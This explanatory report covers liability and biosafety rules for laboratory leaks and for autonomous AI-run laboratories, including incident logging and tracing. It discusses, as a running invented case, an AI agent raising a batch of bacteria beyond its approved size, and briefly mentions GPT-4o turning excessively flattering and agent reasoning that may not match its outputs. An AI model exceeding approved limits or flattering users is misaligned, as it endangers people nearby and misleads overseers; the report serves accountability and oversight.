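The farmers had held out for an admission. The judge, Mr Justice Tugendhat, found that the August offer had been as good as the final settlement, so he ordered them to pay the legal costs that the institute and Merial had run up since the offer expired. In his view the case was "entirely about compensation", and the farmers had no reasonable basis for insisting on more. The settlement left open which organisation's waste had carried the virus and which should have repaired the drain.

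### Why the other farmers lost

The seven farmers without slaughtered herds got nothing. Tugendhat dismissed their claims in March 2009, before any trial, and they did not appeal.

The farmers had relied on negligence, on private nuisance, which protects people from unreasonable interference with their land, and on the rule in the Victorian case *Rylands v Fletcher*, which makes landowners strictly liable for some dangerous things that escape from their property. All three claims failed for much the same reason. The farmers' animals were healthy, and they could not show any physical damage, as Mondaq's *Environmental torts and pure economic loss* explains. They had suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property, and English courts rarely award damages for it.

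Tugendhat followed an older ruling about the same disease. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), a firm of auctioneers sued after the virus escaped from an earlier laboratory at Pirbright. Nobody could sell cattle, so the auctioneers lost their commission. According to E-lawresources' summary of the judgment, they lost their claims both in negligence and under *Rylands v Fletcher*.

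The judge in that case, Mr Justice Widgery, listed other people who lose money when livestock cannot move, including hauliers, dairymen and sellers of cattle feed. Courts are reluctant to impose a duty to all of them because a laboratory could then face claims from much of the rural economy after a single leak, and no insurer could estimate the total in advance. Accepting the farmers' argument in 2009 would have created a duty to every livestock farmer in England and Wales. Mondaq (2009) called the decision reassuring for liability insurers.

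But the rule has the unattractive result that a laboratory can cause a national shutdown and pay only for the animals that died. Anyone who runs a foot-and-mouth laboratory knows that an escape will close markets, so the losses from those closures were easy to foresee, and they were as real as the loss of the animals. Widgery himself accepted that the size of the consequences was not a good enough reason to take away people's rights.

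In the invented case, the customer whose samples were spoiled is like the farmers whose herds were slaughtered, because the leak damaged its property. If the authorities closed the street for a week to disinfect it, a café there would be like the farmers with healthy animals.

### Brucellosis in Lanzhou

The largest of these releases came from a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made animal vaccines. In July and August 2019, it used expired disinfectant, so its waste gas still contained live *Brucella* bacteria. The wind carried them to a nearby veterinary research institute, where staff and students began testing positive that November. Brucellosis causes fever and joint pain that can last for years. By September 2020, the city had confirmed 3,245 cases, and the total later passed 10,000.

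The authorities withdrew the factory's licences for its brucellosis vaccines, and eight people were disciplined. The factory apologised publicly, and the city announced that compensation would begin in October 2020, a little over a year after the leak. Officials had established the source and route of the infections, so thousands of patients did not each have to prove where theirs came from.

### How many infections and escapes there have been

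*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), a review in *The Lancet Microbe*, covers cases found in journals, databases and online reports. It reports 309 people who caught an infection through laboratory work, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes.

Procedural mistakes, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections. Spills caused 7%. For another 13%, the reports gave no cause or the investigators could not find one, which would be a serious problem for anyone claiming compensation. About four in five infections involved microbes of moderate risk, like the one in the invented case. Far more laboratories handle these microbes than the deadliest ones, so their larger share of infections does not mean they are more dangerous.

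The count of 16 escapes is probably too low. In one outbreak, 109 people across 38 American states caught *Salmonella* that investigators linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. Some were children who lived with someone who worked or studied in one. The children's infections were technically escapes, but Blacksell and colleagues could not separate them from those of staff and students, so they counted every case as a laboratory infection.

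The review also depends on what people chose to publish. The United States accounts for 77% of the infections, which probably reflects more reporting there as well as more laboratories. A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, covers 2000 to 2024 and counts 712 infections, more than twice as many as the earlier review. Three more years can hardly explain that difference, so most of it probably comes from finding more reports or counting them differently.

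Compulsory reporting produces much larger numbers. American laboratories working with the most dangerous microbes and toxins sent 639 release reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Only 11 involved an infection, and none of the infected people died or passed the disease on. Many such "releases" never leave the room, so the figure is not comparable with the 16 escapes. It suggests, though, that the public never hears about dozens of accidents for every one that makes somebody ill.

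None of these figures gives the risk per laboratory, because nobody knows how many laboratories exist worldwide, or even how many handle serious pathogens.

### Who paid, who took the blame and what had to be proved

| Accident | Official action | Compensation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1978 | Prosecution of the university, which ended in acquittal | £25,000 to the victim's husband | About 3 years to payment |
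| UCLA, 2008 | Fines, and felony charges that ended in settlements | None in the criminal settlements | Nearly 10 years to the end of the criminal case |
| Texas Tech, 2010 | Recommendations, but no fine from the Board | None reported | 5 years to the end of the investigation |
| Hawaii, 2016 | Fine of $69,300 | $6.7 million | More than 8 years to settlement |
| Pirbright, 2007 | No prosecution | Full payment for slaughtered herds, nothing for other farmers in the case | About 18 months to settlement |
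| Lanzhou, 2019 | Loss of vaccine licences, discipline for eight people | Payments to patients | Just over a year to the start of payments |

Institutions paid far more than individuals did. The University of California covered Harran's legal fees, and Harran himself paid $10,000. Ekins-Coward sued two scientists as well as the university, but reports of her settlement attribute it to the university. Individuals took more of the blame than these payments suggest. Harran spent years facing a possible prison sentence, and an official publicly called Brown careless while Brown was recovering from his injuries.

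The institutions that paid were also large. Universities, a national research institute and a vaccine company can pay a few million dollars. The small software firm in the invented case might not be able to, so its customers and neighbours could win in court and still collect very little.

The universities' fines were small, but commercial laboratories, including cloud laboratories, may face larger ones. In 2022, OSHA proposed penalties of $907,253 against Phoenix Environmental Labs, a testing company in Connecticut, mainly for exposing staff to a toxic solvent. Buntz calls it one of the largest fines ever for a commercial laboratory.

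Only Pirbright tests the idea that sharing a building makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. The shared drain made fault harder to assign, and neither organisation ever admitted any. Yet the farmers with slaughtered herds received full payment years faster than Ekins-Coward, who dealt with a single university. They were fortunate that both defendants could afford to pay and agreed to be liable for the whole amount. If two companies had each refused to pay until a court divided the blame, the farmers could have waited much longer.

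The outcome of the Birmingham prosecution depended on proof of how a microbe travelled, and compensation was simpler in Lanzhou because officials accepted the route. Such proof mattered less in the three university accidents, where the injured person was holding or standing beside the thing that burned or exploded. The arguments there were about training, supervision and employment status. At Pirbright, better proof would not have helped the farmers with healthy animals, who lost even though the judgment identified the site as the source of the outbreak.

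## Tracing a harm to its cause

The Birmingham prosecution failed because nobody could show how the virus had travelled between two floors. An autonomous laboratory should leave better evidence, since its software can record every command and sensor reading. But the records have to cover the right things and be kept until somebody asks for them.

### Working back from the harm

Investigators would start with physical evidence. They would test the patient or the spoiled samples, look for the same substance on the equipment, and try to find where it escaped. Machine commands and sensor readings show what the equipment was doing at that place and time. Investigators can then trace the command that led to the release back to the agent's output, and from there to the instructions and measurements the agent received. They also need records of any human approvals and of the software versions, because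 an agent may behave differently after an update.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had at the time. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice, though the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind. One incident can have causes in several groups. In the protein project, for example, GPT-5 overfilled the wells, and the checking program had no rule against it.

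A bad plan, a bad limit, a failed sensor and a skipped check can all cause the same spill. An investigator can identify a bad plan by comparing the agent's output with its instructions. If the instructions set a maximum of 5 litres and the agent asked for 8, the plan was wrong. If nobody had told the agent about the maximum, the mistake was made before the agent wrote the plan. The investigator can find a bad limit by comparing the software's settings with the approval they were supposed to enforce. The change history should show who entered the number.

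A failed sensor is harder to identify because its readings may look normal. The investigator needs independent evidence, such as video or a later test of the sensor. For a suspected skipped check, the investigator can look for the check's timestamped result. If there is no result, the check probably never ran, and if the result was a refusal, somebody may have overridden it.

### Safe-SDL's staged log

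*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety proposal published in February, would have a laboratory's software build much of this record as it works. The software would treat each physical operation as a transaction with several stages:

1. The agent requests a change, and the log stores the request with the agent's reasoning.
2. The software reserves the equipment and records the current sensor readings.
3. A digital twin simulates the whole operation.
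4. The software tests the simulated result against the safety limits.
5. If the operation passes, the machines carry it out, and the software stops them if the readings depart too far from the prediction.
6. The software confirms that the result matches the request.

If the test or the operation fails, the software cancels the transaction and logs the failure. An investigator could then look for the stage where the error occurred. If a dangerous request passed the test, the most likely causes would be the limits or the simulation. If the readings differed from the prediction only once the machines were running, the investigator would check the equipment and the accuracy of the simulation.

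However, the machine may not receive the command the agent chose. *Safe-SDL* gives each hazard a function, *h*, that is positive in safe conditions and zero at the edge of safety. For overheating, *h* could be the maximum temperature minus the current one. The closer *h* gets to zero, the more slowly the controller lets it fall. If the agent's command would break that rule, the controller substitutes the nearest command that obeys it, which is the *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>AI</sub>‖², where *u*<sub>AI</sub> is the agent's command. The log has to record both commands, or an investigator could blame the agent for a command the controller substituted.

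The proposal also assigns responsibility. Scientists and principal investigators answer for planning, safety engineers and compliance officers for the limits, and system integrators and equipment vendors for execution. Naming these people in advance would make it harder for everyone to blame someone else after an accident. But no court has to follow the scheme, and it gives no separate role to the agent developer or the model provider, so a scientist could be responsible for a plan that another company's software made overnight. Responsibility for a limit can also be divided, since the university knows what its committee approved but the operator's engineers may enter the number.

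*Safe-SDL* describes an agent that asks to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300°C, the software rejects the request, and the agent plans to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes instead. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but gives no date or record of the run. It links the example to a laboratory platform, but none of the four trials of that platform described in *UniLabOS* (2025) includes a prevented overheating. The closest is an electrolysis run in which the software reduced the current to protect a catalyst when water quality fell. *Safe-SDL* also leaves results from real deployments to later versions, so the overheating example is best treated as an illustration.

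In a *UniLabOS* trial at a battery laboratory, the platform linked each cell's test results to the electrolyte and raw materials that went into it. After a contamination, a similar record could identify every sample that had received liquid from the same bottle. The trial did not test *Safe-SDL*'s staged log, although both papers use the abbreviation CRUTD. In *UniLabOS*, it stands for create, read, update, transfer and delete, which are operations on materials and their records.

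### The October 2026 framework

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed record. The paper shares a contact author with *Safe-SDL* and uses the name Safe-SDL for its own safety checks, so its framework isn't an independent check on the earlier paper.

The proposed ledger records six kinds of event: the agent's proposal, the safety decision, the dispatch of the command, the device's acknowledgement, completion, and any attempt to undo the action. It links each event to the events that led to it. It also records two times for each event, one from the controlling computer and one from the device, because clocks drift and messages can arrive late. The order in which messages arrive therefore doesn't prove which event happened first.

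The ledger would distinguish a command that a device has accepted from one it has completed. It would also mark sensor readings that are missing or out of date. An investigator could then tell whether a sensor had wrongly reported a cap or had reported nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also want a main label for every failed or aborted run, based on the first event that prevented it from finishing normally. The label would separate a wrong proposal by the model from an invalid command, unavailable equipment, a device fault or a safety stop. The invented accident might not get a label. The batch size was within the software's limits, the sensor reported no fault, and the robot kept working, so the system could have recorded a normal run. The scheme also has no label for a limit that somebody set too high.

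Much of this has not been built yet. The team has control software, connections to devices and a basic log of commands, device events and raw messages. The linked ledger is still a proposal, and the team has not tested replay from start to finish or collected safety statistics on real hardware. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the current log needs more protection against changes by someone with privileged access. *Safe-SDL* proposes cryptographic signatures and permanent storage for this, but does not report testing them against tampering.

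### A fault that researchers did trace

Delley and colleagues demonstrated tracing on a real robot. Their system stores the modelled state of the bench before, during and after each block of commands, along with video and a line-by-line log, all synchronized to one clock. In one experiment, the last of eight pipette channels seemed to deliver far too little dye, and the agent designed tests to find out why.

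With dry tips, all eight channels delivered the same amount. When the robot first used channels 1 to 7 to mix the dye, channel 8 appeared to deliver about 28% too little. When it mixed with channels 2 to 8 instead, the apparent shortfall moved to channel 1. Mixing had left dye inside the seven tips the robot used, which added about 41% to what they delivered. Channel 8 was working properly, but anyone who relied on the first readings might have blamed its manufacturer.

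The original log alone would not have settled this. The extra tests were easy to run because the experiment used only dye and water, and the agent could repeat the suspect step. After a leak of bacteria, investigators would need to repeat the step with a harmless substitute, and staff might already have cleaned or repaired the equipment.

### What defeats tracing

Replaying an agent's decision may produce a different decision. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Zhang and colleagues note that clock drift and device noise may also make a replayed experiment differ. A fair replay needs the same model version, settings and surrounding software.

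Even a fair replay only shows what the agent tends to do. Suppose it raises the batch size in 30 out of 100 replays. The developer should probably have found that problem in testing, but only the original log can show what the agent did on the night. Replays are more useful for testing an explanation. If the increases stop when investigators add the approved size to the agent's instructions, leaving it out probably mattered. The agent's written reasoning may help too, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match how a model reached its output.

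The model may also have changed since the accident. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, investigators can only test a different one. A list of changes helps, but it may not identify the cause. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem together.

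Logs can be deleted before anyone knows an accident has happened. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored neither. In Lanzhou, the first positive tests came about three months after the leak. After a similar delay, a laboratory relying on a model provider's 30-day log would find the entries from the time of the leak already deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where accidents are more likely or could be more severe, which should include laboratories that grow pathogens.

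The organisations that hold the logs may themselves be under suspicion. The operator probably has the machine records, and the agent developer or model provider may have the agent's. Each has a reason to release only what helps its own case. A cryptographic signature can show that someone later altered an entry, but not that the software failed to record an event. Sending copies to an outside organisation as the laboratory works would protect the entries better, though customers might object to sharing confidential research.

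Genome sequencing can show that the bacterium in a patient closely matches a laboratory's stock, which is strong evidence of where the infection came from, but it can't show who left the tube open. If two customers use the same strain, it may not even show whose tube it was. The shared drain at Pirbright left the same kind of doubt.

### When the accident itself is evidence of fault

A claimant doesn't always need to reconstruct the whole accident. Under *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a court may infer fault from the accident itself. The rule comes from *Byrne v Boadle*, an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and injured a pedestrian. The pedestrian couldn't show what had gone wrong inside, but the court accepted the fall as evidence of negligence.

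The details vary between American states, but in general the accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence or a defective product, and the evidence must sufficiently rule out causes for which the defendant isn't responsible. In most states the jury may then infer fault but doesn't have to. In a few, the law presumes fault unless the defendant rebuts it.

*Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) argues that this rule suits robots well. On this view, a robot's software is like the inside of the warehouse, and the claimant doesn't have to find the faulty line of code if recordings show what happened around the robot. California had 86 reported accidents involving cars in autonomous mode between 2014 and September 2018. Casey says the authorities assigned fault in all of them without direct access to the software, and blamed the automated system in only two.

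That record is encouraging, but none of those decisions formally used *res ipsa loquitur*, and many of the accidents were easy to judge because a human driver had clearly made a mistake. Recordings can also mislead. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief watched the video and concluded that no human driver could have stopped in time. But the car had other sensors that could detect a person in the dark, and investigators later blamed Uber.

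Laboratory accidents are harder to fit into the rule. Careful laboratories sometimes have leaks, so a leak alone may not suggest negligence. A robot that keeps working beside an open tube of bacteria is stronger evidence of it. The claimant must still connect the fault to a particular defendant, and Casey accepts that showing somebody unidentified was careless isn't enough. The neighbours in the invented case could most easily connect the fault to the operator, which controlled the room. They would need more evidence against the agent developer or the robot maker.

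The rule can still help them get that evidence. Once a court allows the inference, the defendant has a strong reason to produce any logs that might clear it of blame. European Union product law also pushes defendants to produce evidence, through compelled disclosure and legal presumptions.

### Five records for the invented case

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The committee's approval and the messages passing it on | Whether the operator and agent developer knew the approved batch size |
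| The agent's inputs and outputs, with the model version | Whether the agent had the approved size when it chose a larger one |
| The software's limits, their change history and the result of the check | Who allowed the larger size, and whether the check ran |
| Robot commands, raw sensor readings, video and service history | How the tube came to be open, and whether the sensor was faulty or badly maintained |
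| Laboratory swabs, the spoiled samples and patients' test results, with genome sequences | Whether the same bacterium caused all the harm, and how it probably spread |

Several organisations would hold these records. The university has the approval, the agent developer or model provider may have the agent's exchanges, the operator has the machine logs, and hospitals have the patients' results. An investigator who could see only the operator's records might find the open tube without learning why the batch was so large.

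Even all five records might not show whether a batch of the approved size would have escaped too. To find out, investigators could prepare batches of a harmless bacterium in both sizes, leave the tubes uncapped and repeat the robot's movements. If both batches spilled, the operator and the robot maker would have more to explain than the agent developer. If only the larger batch spilled, the main question would be why the software allowed the larger size.

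## Safety rules and the people they hold responsible

Safety rules name the people responsible for a laboratory before anything goes wrong. A regulator can usually punish a breach without proving that it made anyone ill, so uncertainty about how a microbe travelled matters less to a regulator than to a victim seeking compensation. But no single set of American biosafety rules covers every laboratory. The duties depend on who funds the research, what the laboratory handles and who employs its staff.

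### The institution and the principal investigator

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) attaches biosafety rules to its research funding. The current rules, the NIH Guidelines, cover work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, roughly DNA or RNA that people have joined together or manufactured. If an institution receives any NIH support for such work, all the work of this kind that it conducts or sponsors in the United States must comply, whoever pays for it. A university therefore keeps its duties when it sends an experiment to a cloud laboratory. A company can also count as an institution, but a cloud laboratory with no NIH support doesn't take on these duties itself.

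The Guidelines leave out microbes that nobody has modified, however dangerous they are. Many universities ask their biosafety committees to review that work anyway.

The principal investigator has most of the everyday duties. The Guidelines, as excerpted in the University of South Carolina's *Principal Investigator Responsibilities*, make this scientist responsible for full compliance on the institution's behalf. The investigator must train the laboratory's staff, supervise their safety, correct errors that could lead to a release and keep the containment working. An investigator who hires a cloud laboratory has these same duties in a laboratory that another company runs.

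Under the Guidelines, NIH can suspend, limit or end funding for the project and for other recombinant research at the institution, or require advance approval of the institution's projects. It doesn't issue fines. These penalties are a serious threat to a university with hundreds of grants, but not to a company that takes no NIH money.

### The responsible official

Stricter federal rules cover "select agents", which are microbes and toxins on a federal list because they could severely threaten public health, such as the Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin. These rules, published as *Select Agents and Toxins* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), apply to companies as well as universities. Nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without registering, unless an exemption applies.

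Each registered organisation must appoint a responsible official, whom the government approves after a security check. This person needs the authority to enforce the rules and must be physically present at the site, not just reachable by phone or video. The official can have alternates. A customer in another city could still order experiments from a cloud laboratory, but the laboratory couldn't run its safety programme remotely.

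eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table* lists a maximum civil fine of $435,272 for an individual and $870,549 for anyone else, such as a company. The government can also suspend or revoke the registration, which stops the work at once. A violation is more serious if it contributed to someone's exposure, or if the responsible official should have known about it, according to the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Determinations regarding the amount of penalties*. An official who never checked what the software was doing overnight could therefore make the organisation's violation more serious.

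The select agent rules exempt small amounts of some toxins, including up to 100 milligrams of certain staphylococcal toxins under one principal investigator's control. If an AI agent scaled up production past that amount overnight, an unregistered laboratory could break the rules without anyone having decided to work with a select agent.

### The employer

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, holds employers, including private ones, responsible for following its rules. The general duty clause of the federal workplace safety law requires employers to protect their employees from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA's laboratory standard also requires a written plan for handling hazardous chemicals, staff training and a named person to help run the plan.

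OSHA has no general standard for infectious microbes in laboratories. One standard covers microbes carried in human blood, such as HIV, but for most others inspectors have to rely on the general duty clause. Although the government's biosafety manual is only advisory, inspectors can cite it as evidence that laboratories recognise a hazard and know how to reduce it. OSHA also has no standard specifically for robots, so it applies its general rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during repairs.

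In January 2025, OSHA set its maximum penalty at $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. An inspection can find several violations, so the total proposed fine can be higher, like the $907,253 the Connecticut testing company faced.

### Britain, the European Union and China

British law regulates the employer and the premises, whoever funds the research. Employers must control the risks from biological agents at work. Anyone who keeps genetically modified organisms in containment must assess the risks and notify the authorities of all but the simplest work. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires employers to protect people they don't employ, so far as is reasonably practicable. A British regulator can therefore prosecute a laboratory for endangering its neighbours, whereas OSHA's general duty protects only the employer's own staff.

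The European Union has two main directives in this area, which member states turn into national law. One requires employers to protect workers from biological agents, and the other puts duties on the "user" of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning the person or organisation responsible for containing them. Both require serious accidents to be reported immediately to the national authority.

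China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, assigns responsibility to individuals more directly. The institution that sets up a pathogen laboratory must manage its safety, and the institution's legal representative and the head of the laboratory are responsible for it. Private individuals may not set up such laboratories. Even before the law took effect, the authorities disciplined eight people after the Lanzhou leak.

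| Rules | Trigger | Who has the duty | Main penalties | Are private laboratories covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | Recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA | Institution and principal investigator | Loss of NIH funding | Only if they have NIH support |
| US select agent rules | A listed microbe or toxin | Registered organisation and responsible official | Fines up to $870,549, loss of registration | Yes |
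| OSHA rules | Hazards to employees | Employer | Up to $16,550 per serious violation, or $165,514 if wilful or repeated | Yes |
| British safety law | Risks to workers or the public, including from modified organisms | Employer, or whoever is responsible for containment | Unlimited fines, and up to two years in prison for individuals | Yes |
| EU directives | Biological agents at work, or modified micro-organisms in containment | Employer or user | Set by each member state | Yes |
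| China's Biosecurity Law | Pathogen laboratories and biotechnology research | Institution, its legal representative and the head of the laboratory | Orders to stop, fines for some breaches, dismissal | Yes |

The NIH Guidelines are the main American rules on containing modified microbes that aren't dangerous enough to be select agents, but they are the only rules in the table that depend on funding. A private American laboratory working with such microbes may have no national biosafety regulator apart from OSHA. Some cities have added their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, for instance, requires private companies that use recombinant DNA to follow the NIH Guidelines.

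### NIH's draft policy of August 2026

NIH wants to replace the Guidelines. It published a draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) on 19 August 2026 and accepted comments until 19 October. No final version had appeared by early December. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final text, so the current Guidelines will apply until at least the middle of 2027.

The draft's biggest change is to what the rules cover. It includes unmodified microbes that cause disease in people, as well as toxins and prions, the misfolded proteins behind some brain diseases, but drops genetically modified plants. Because the draft is about risks to human health, it would not cover a leak of unmodified foot-and-mouth virus like the one at Pirbright, although separate American rules cover that virus.

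The draft also requires much faster reporting. Under the present system, set out in NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, institutions have 30 days to report significant accidents, illnesses and violations. They must report immediately if someone is clearly exposed at biosafety level 2, or possibly exposed at levels 3 and 4.

Under the draft, an institution would have to notify NIH "within 24 hours or as soon as the institution becomes aware" of any of these events:

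- a confirmed or possible infection acquired in the laboratory
- a release that could put the community at risk
- any incident at biosafety level 3 or 4, including an equipment failure when the backup worked
- an exposure at level 2 that needs treatment specific to the microbe, beyond first aid
- a violation of the policy at any level, such as working without the biosafety committee's approval

A full report would follow within 30 days. Less serious incidents would go only to the institution's committee. Staff generally wouldn't have to report a minor spill of a low-risk microbe if it stayed contained and they cleaned it up properly.

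The institution would then post its incident reports on a public website, including those too minor to report to NIH. For a serious incident, it would post the report and NIH's final response within 30 days of that response. It could redact some information, and the reports would have to stay online for at least five years. At present, people can get incident reports through freedom of information requests, according to an NIH comparison (2026). Automatic publication would help researchers who want to know how often autonomous laboratories fail, because outsiders can't easily request a report on an accident they haven't heard about.

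Publication could also make people less willing to report. NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026) records that participants at a meeting with campus safety professionals told the agency that anonymous reporting would encourage people to come forward without fear of punishment. Under the draft's confidential scheme for near misses, institutions could send voluntary reports to a new national data centre, which would remove identifying details and study the results. NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions, as long as the incident caused no infection or release into the environment.

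This scheme would suit some failures of autonomous laboratories. If an agent requests a dangerous volume and the software blocks it, nobody has broken a rule, and other laboratories could learn from the mistake. But if the software lets the agent exceed an approved batch size and nothing leaks, the institution has probably violated the policy. It would then have to report the event to NIH within a day and later publish it. The confidential scheme would therefore offer little protection when an agent had exceeded its approved limits. The promise also covers only NIH, so the draft would not stop OSHA or a victim's lawyer from using what they learned.

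### Rules written for a person at the bench

Artificial intelligence appears once in the draft policy, in the definition of a novel organism, which includes organisms designed with its help. The draft has no provision for software that chooses and runs experiments. The investigator would still have to supervise "laboratory staff" and correct their errors, but it isn't clear how often that would mean checking the software's plans.

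The select agent rules have a similar problem. Only approved individuals may have access to a listed microbe, and access includes the ability to "carry, use, or manipulate" it. A customer who can tell a robot to open a tube and pour out its contents arguably has that ability, even from another country, and would need approval. An AI agent can't apply because it isn't an individual. The government could treat the agent as equipment and hold the approved people at the site responsible for it, which seems the most natural reading. But the laboratory must also record who removes a microbe from storage, and an entry that lists only the robot wouldn't identify a person.

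OSHA's laboratory standard applies to work on a laboratory scale, with containers that can be "easily and safely manipulated by one person". A robot could handle much larger vessels, and the employer would then have to follow OSHA's general industry rules on chemicals. Those rules may be stricter, so staff wouldn't necessarily lose protection, but the laboratory might not notice that different rules applied.

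Regulators can write rules for machines. A federal policy of 5 November 2026 on buying synthetic DNA covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the synthesizer must not run any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under set conditions. This applies whether a scientist or an agent placed the order. A similar rule could require robots to reject any batch larger than the approved size.

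### Private laboratories and foreign customers

Like the Guidelines, the DNA policy applies only to recipients of federal research money. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, but privately funded laboratories face no such penalty. NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the screening rules to every supplier. Bills in both chambers would provide a basis for that.

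The campaign group Biosafety Now made the same argument about biosafety when it asked NIH to make its new policy universal and have it written into law, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026). The draft policy remains a condition of funding, and NIH only encourages everyone else to follow it. NIH can attach conditions to its own grants, but a binding rule for every private laboratory would need authority from elsewhere, most obviously from Congress.

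Cloud laboratories complicate even the part that NIH controls. One passage in the draft covers research without NIH funding only when it takes place at an institution that receives NIH money, but another makes such an institution responsible for everything it conducts or sponsors. If a university used a company's grant for work in a private cloud laboratory, the second passage would cover the work, but the first apparently wouldn't. The draft also requires a written assurance from "the institution conducting the research", which might mean that the operator needs its own assurance and its own biosafety committee. NIH could settle both points with a sentence or two in the final version.

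Research that crosses national borders creates a further gap. The NIH Guidelines apply to research abroad if NIH funds it, or if it tests certain NIH-funded materials in people. They generally wouldn't cover an experiment that an American university ran with its own money in a London cloud laboratory, though the London operator would have to follow British law. There would be less protection if a British company hired a private laboratory in the United States. British containment rules wouldn't apply there, and neither would the NIH Guidelines unless the operator had NIH support. That would leave OSHA's rules, any local rules and, for the most dangerous microbes, the select agent rules.

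China's Biosecurity Law is stricter. It allows only organisations legally established in China to carry out medium-risk and high-risk biotechnology research, so a foreign customer would need a Chinese institution to take responsibility for the work.

### Research exemptions in European law

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption does not distinguish between universities and companies, so a firm that sold an agent only for running experiments could probably claim it. An agent that also ran quality checks in a factory would not qualify, because research would not be its only purpose. A general-purpose model like GPT-5 would not qualify either, so the agent's developer might be exempt while the model's provider was not.

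A second exclusion covers the research and testing that developers do before they put an AI system on the market or into service. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". The drafters presumably thought of a laboratory as a safe place to try things out, but it is the real-world setting for an agent that controls robots and bacteria. Read literally, the definition could leave a trial with live pathogens inside the exclusion.

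The exemptions may matter little for many laboratory agents, because they probably remove duties that would not have applied anyway. The Act's heaviest duties, including keeping logs and arranging human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses covers fields such as hiring, credit and policing, but does not include choosing laboratory experiments. Software that performs a safety function in a regulated product may still count as high-risk by another route.

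The Machinery Regulation, due to replace the EU's current machinery directive on 20 January 2027, excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". The current directive has almost the same wording, and the European Commission's guide to it limits the exclusion to equipment that is built for particular research projects and will go out of use when those projects end. A robot arm from a catalogue doesn't qualify just because a laboratory bought it, and neither does equipment permanently installed for general research.

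A cloud laboratory's main robots should therefore fall under the Regulation. An experimental rig that a research group built for one project might not, even though it is more likely to have untested parts. The group's employer would still have duties under separate EU rules on work equipment.

### Duties that do not depend on who chose the experiment

These gaps are smaller than they may seem, because most of the duties belong to an employer or an institution and don't change when software chooses the experiment. An employer has to protect a technician from an open tube of bacteria whether a professor, a student or an agent requested the experiment. The investigator must also keep the containment working. An institution that hands its planning to an agent has chosen to work that way, and none of these rules lets it pass its duties to the software.

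That argument is strongest for equipment, training and emergency plans, which the operator controls directly. It is weaker where the regulator has to prove knowledge. To uphold a citation, OSHA generally has to prove that the employer knew about the dangerous condition or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. If an agent changed the batch size at two in the morning, the operator might say no one could have known. OSHA could answer that a diligent operator would have set a limit or an alarm, because agents are known to make unexpected choices. That answer would become more convincing as reports of such choices accumulate.

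British law makes this defence harder because, once prosecutors show that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Entering the approved batch size in the software would have taken little effort.

The argument also doesn't help with a party that has no duty. The agent developer and the model provider don't run the laboratory or employ its staff, so most of these rules don't apply to them, even when their mistake started the accident.

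### Reports and fines in the invented case

The university's duties in the invented accident depend first on whether the bacterium was genetically modified. If it was, and the university had NIH support for recombinant research, the current Guidelines apply. The technician's exposure would require an immediate report to NIH and the university's biosafety committee, and the principal investigator would have 30 days to report the unapproved batch. If the bacterium was not modified, the university might not have to report to NIH, even though its own committee had approved the work.

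The draft policy would remove that distinction. The infection, the release and the oversized batch would each require notice within 24 hours, assuming NIH treats the university as the sponsor of the work. But the cloud laboratory would learn of the accident first. Unless its contract required it to tell the university promptly, the deadline could depend on when someone at the laboratory got in touch.

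The operator might not have to tell OSHA even if an infected technician spends a week in hospital. Employers must report a work-related hospital stay only if the admission comes within 24 hours of the incident, and infections often take days to develop. The technician could still complain to OSHA, and doctors have to report certain diseases to state or local health departments, so officials might learn of the outbreak without a report from the operator.

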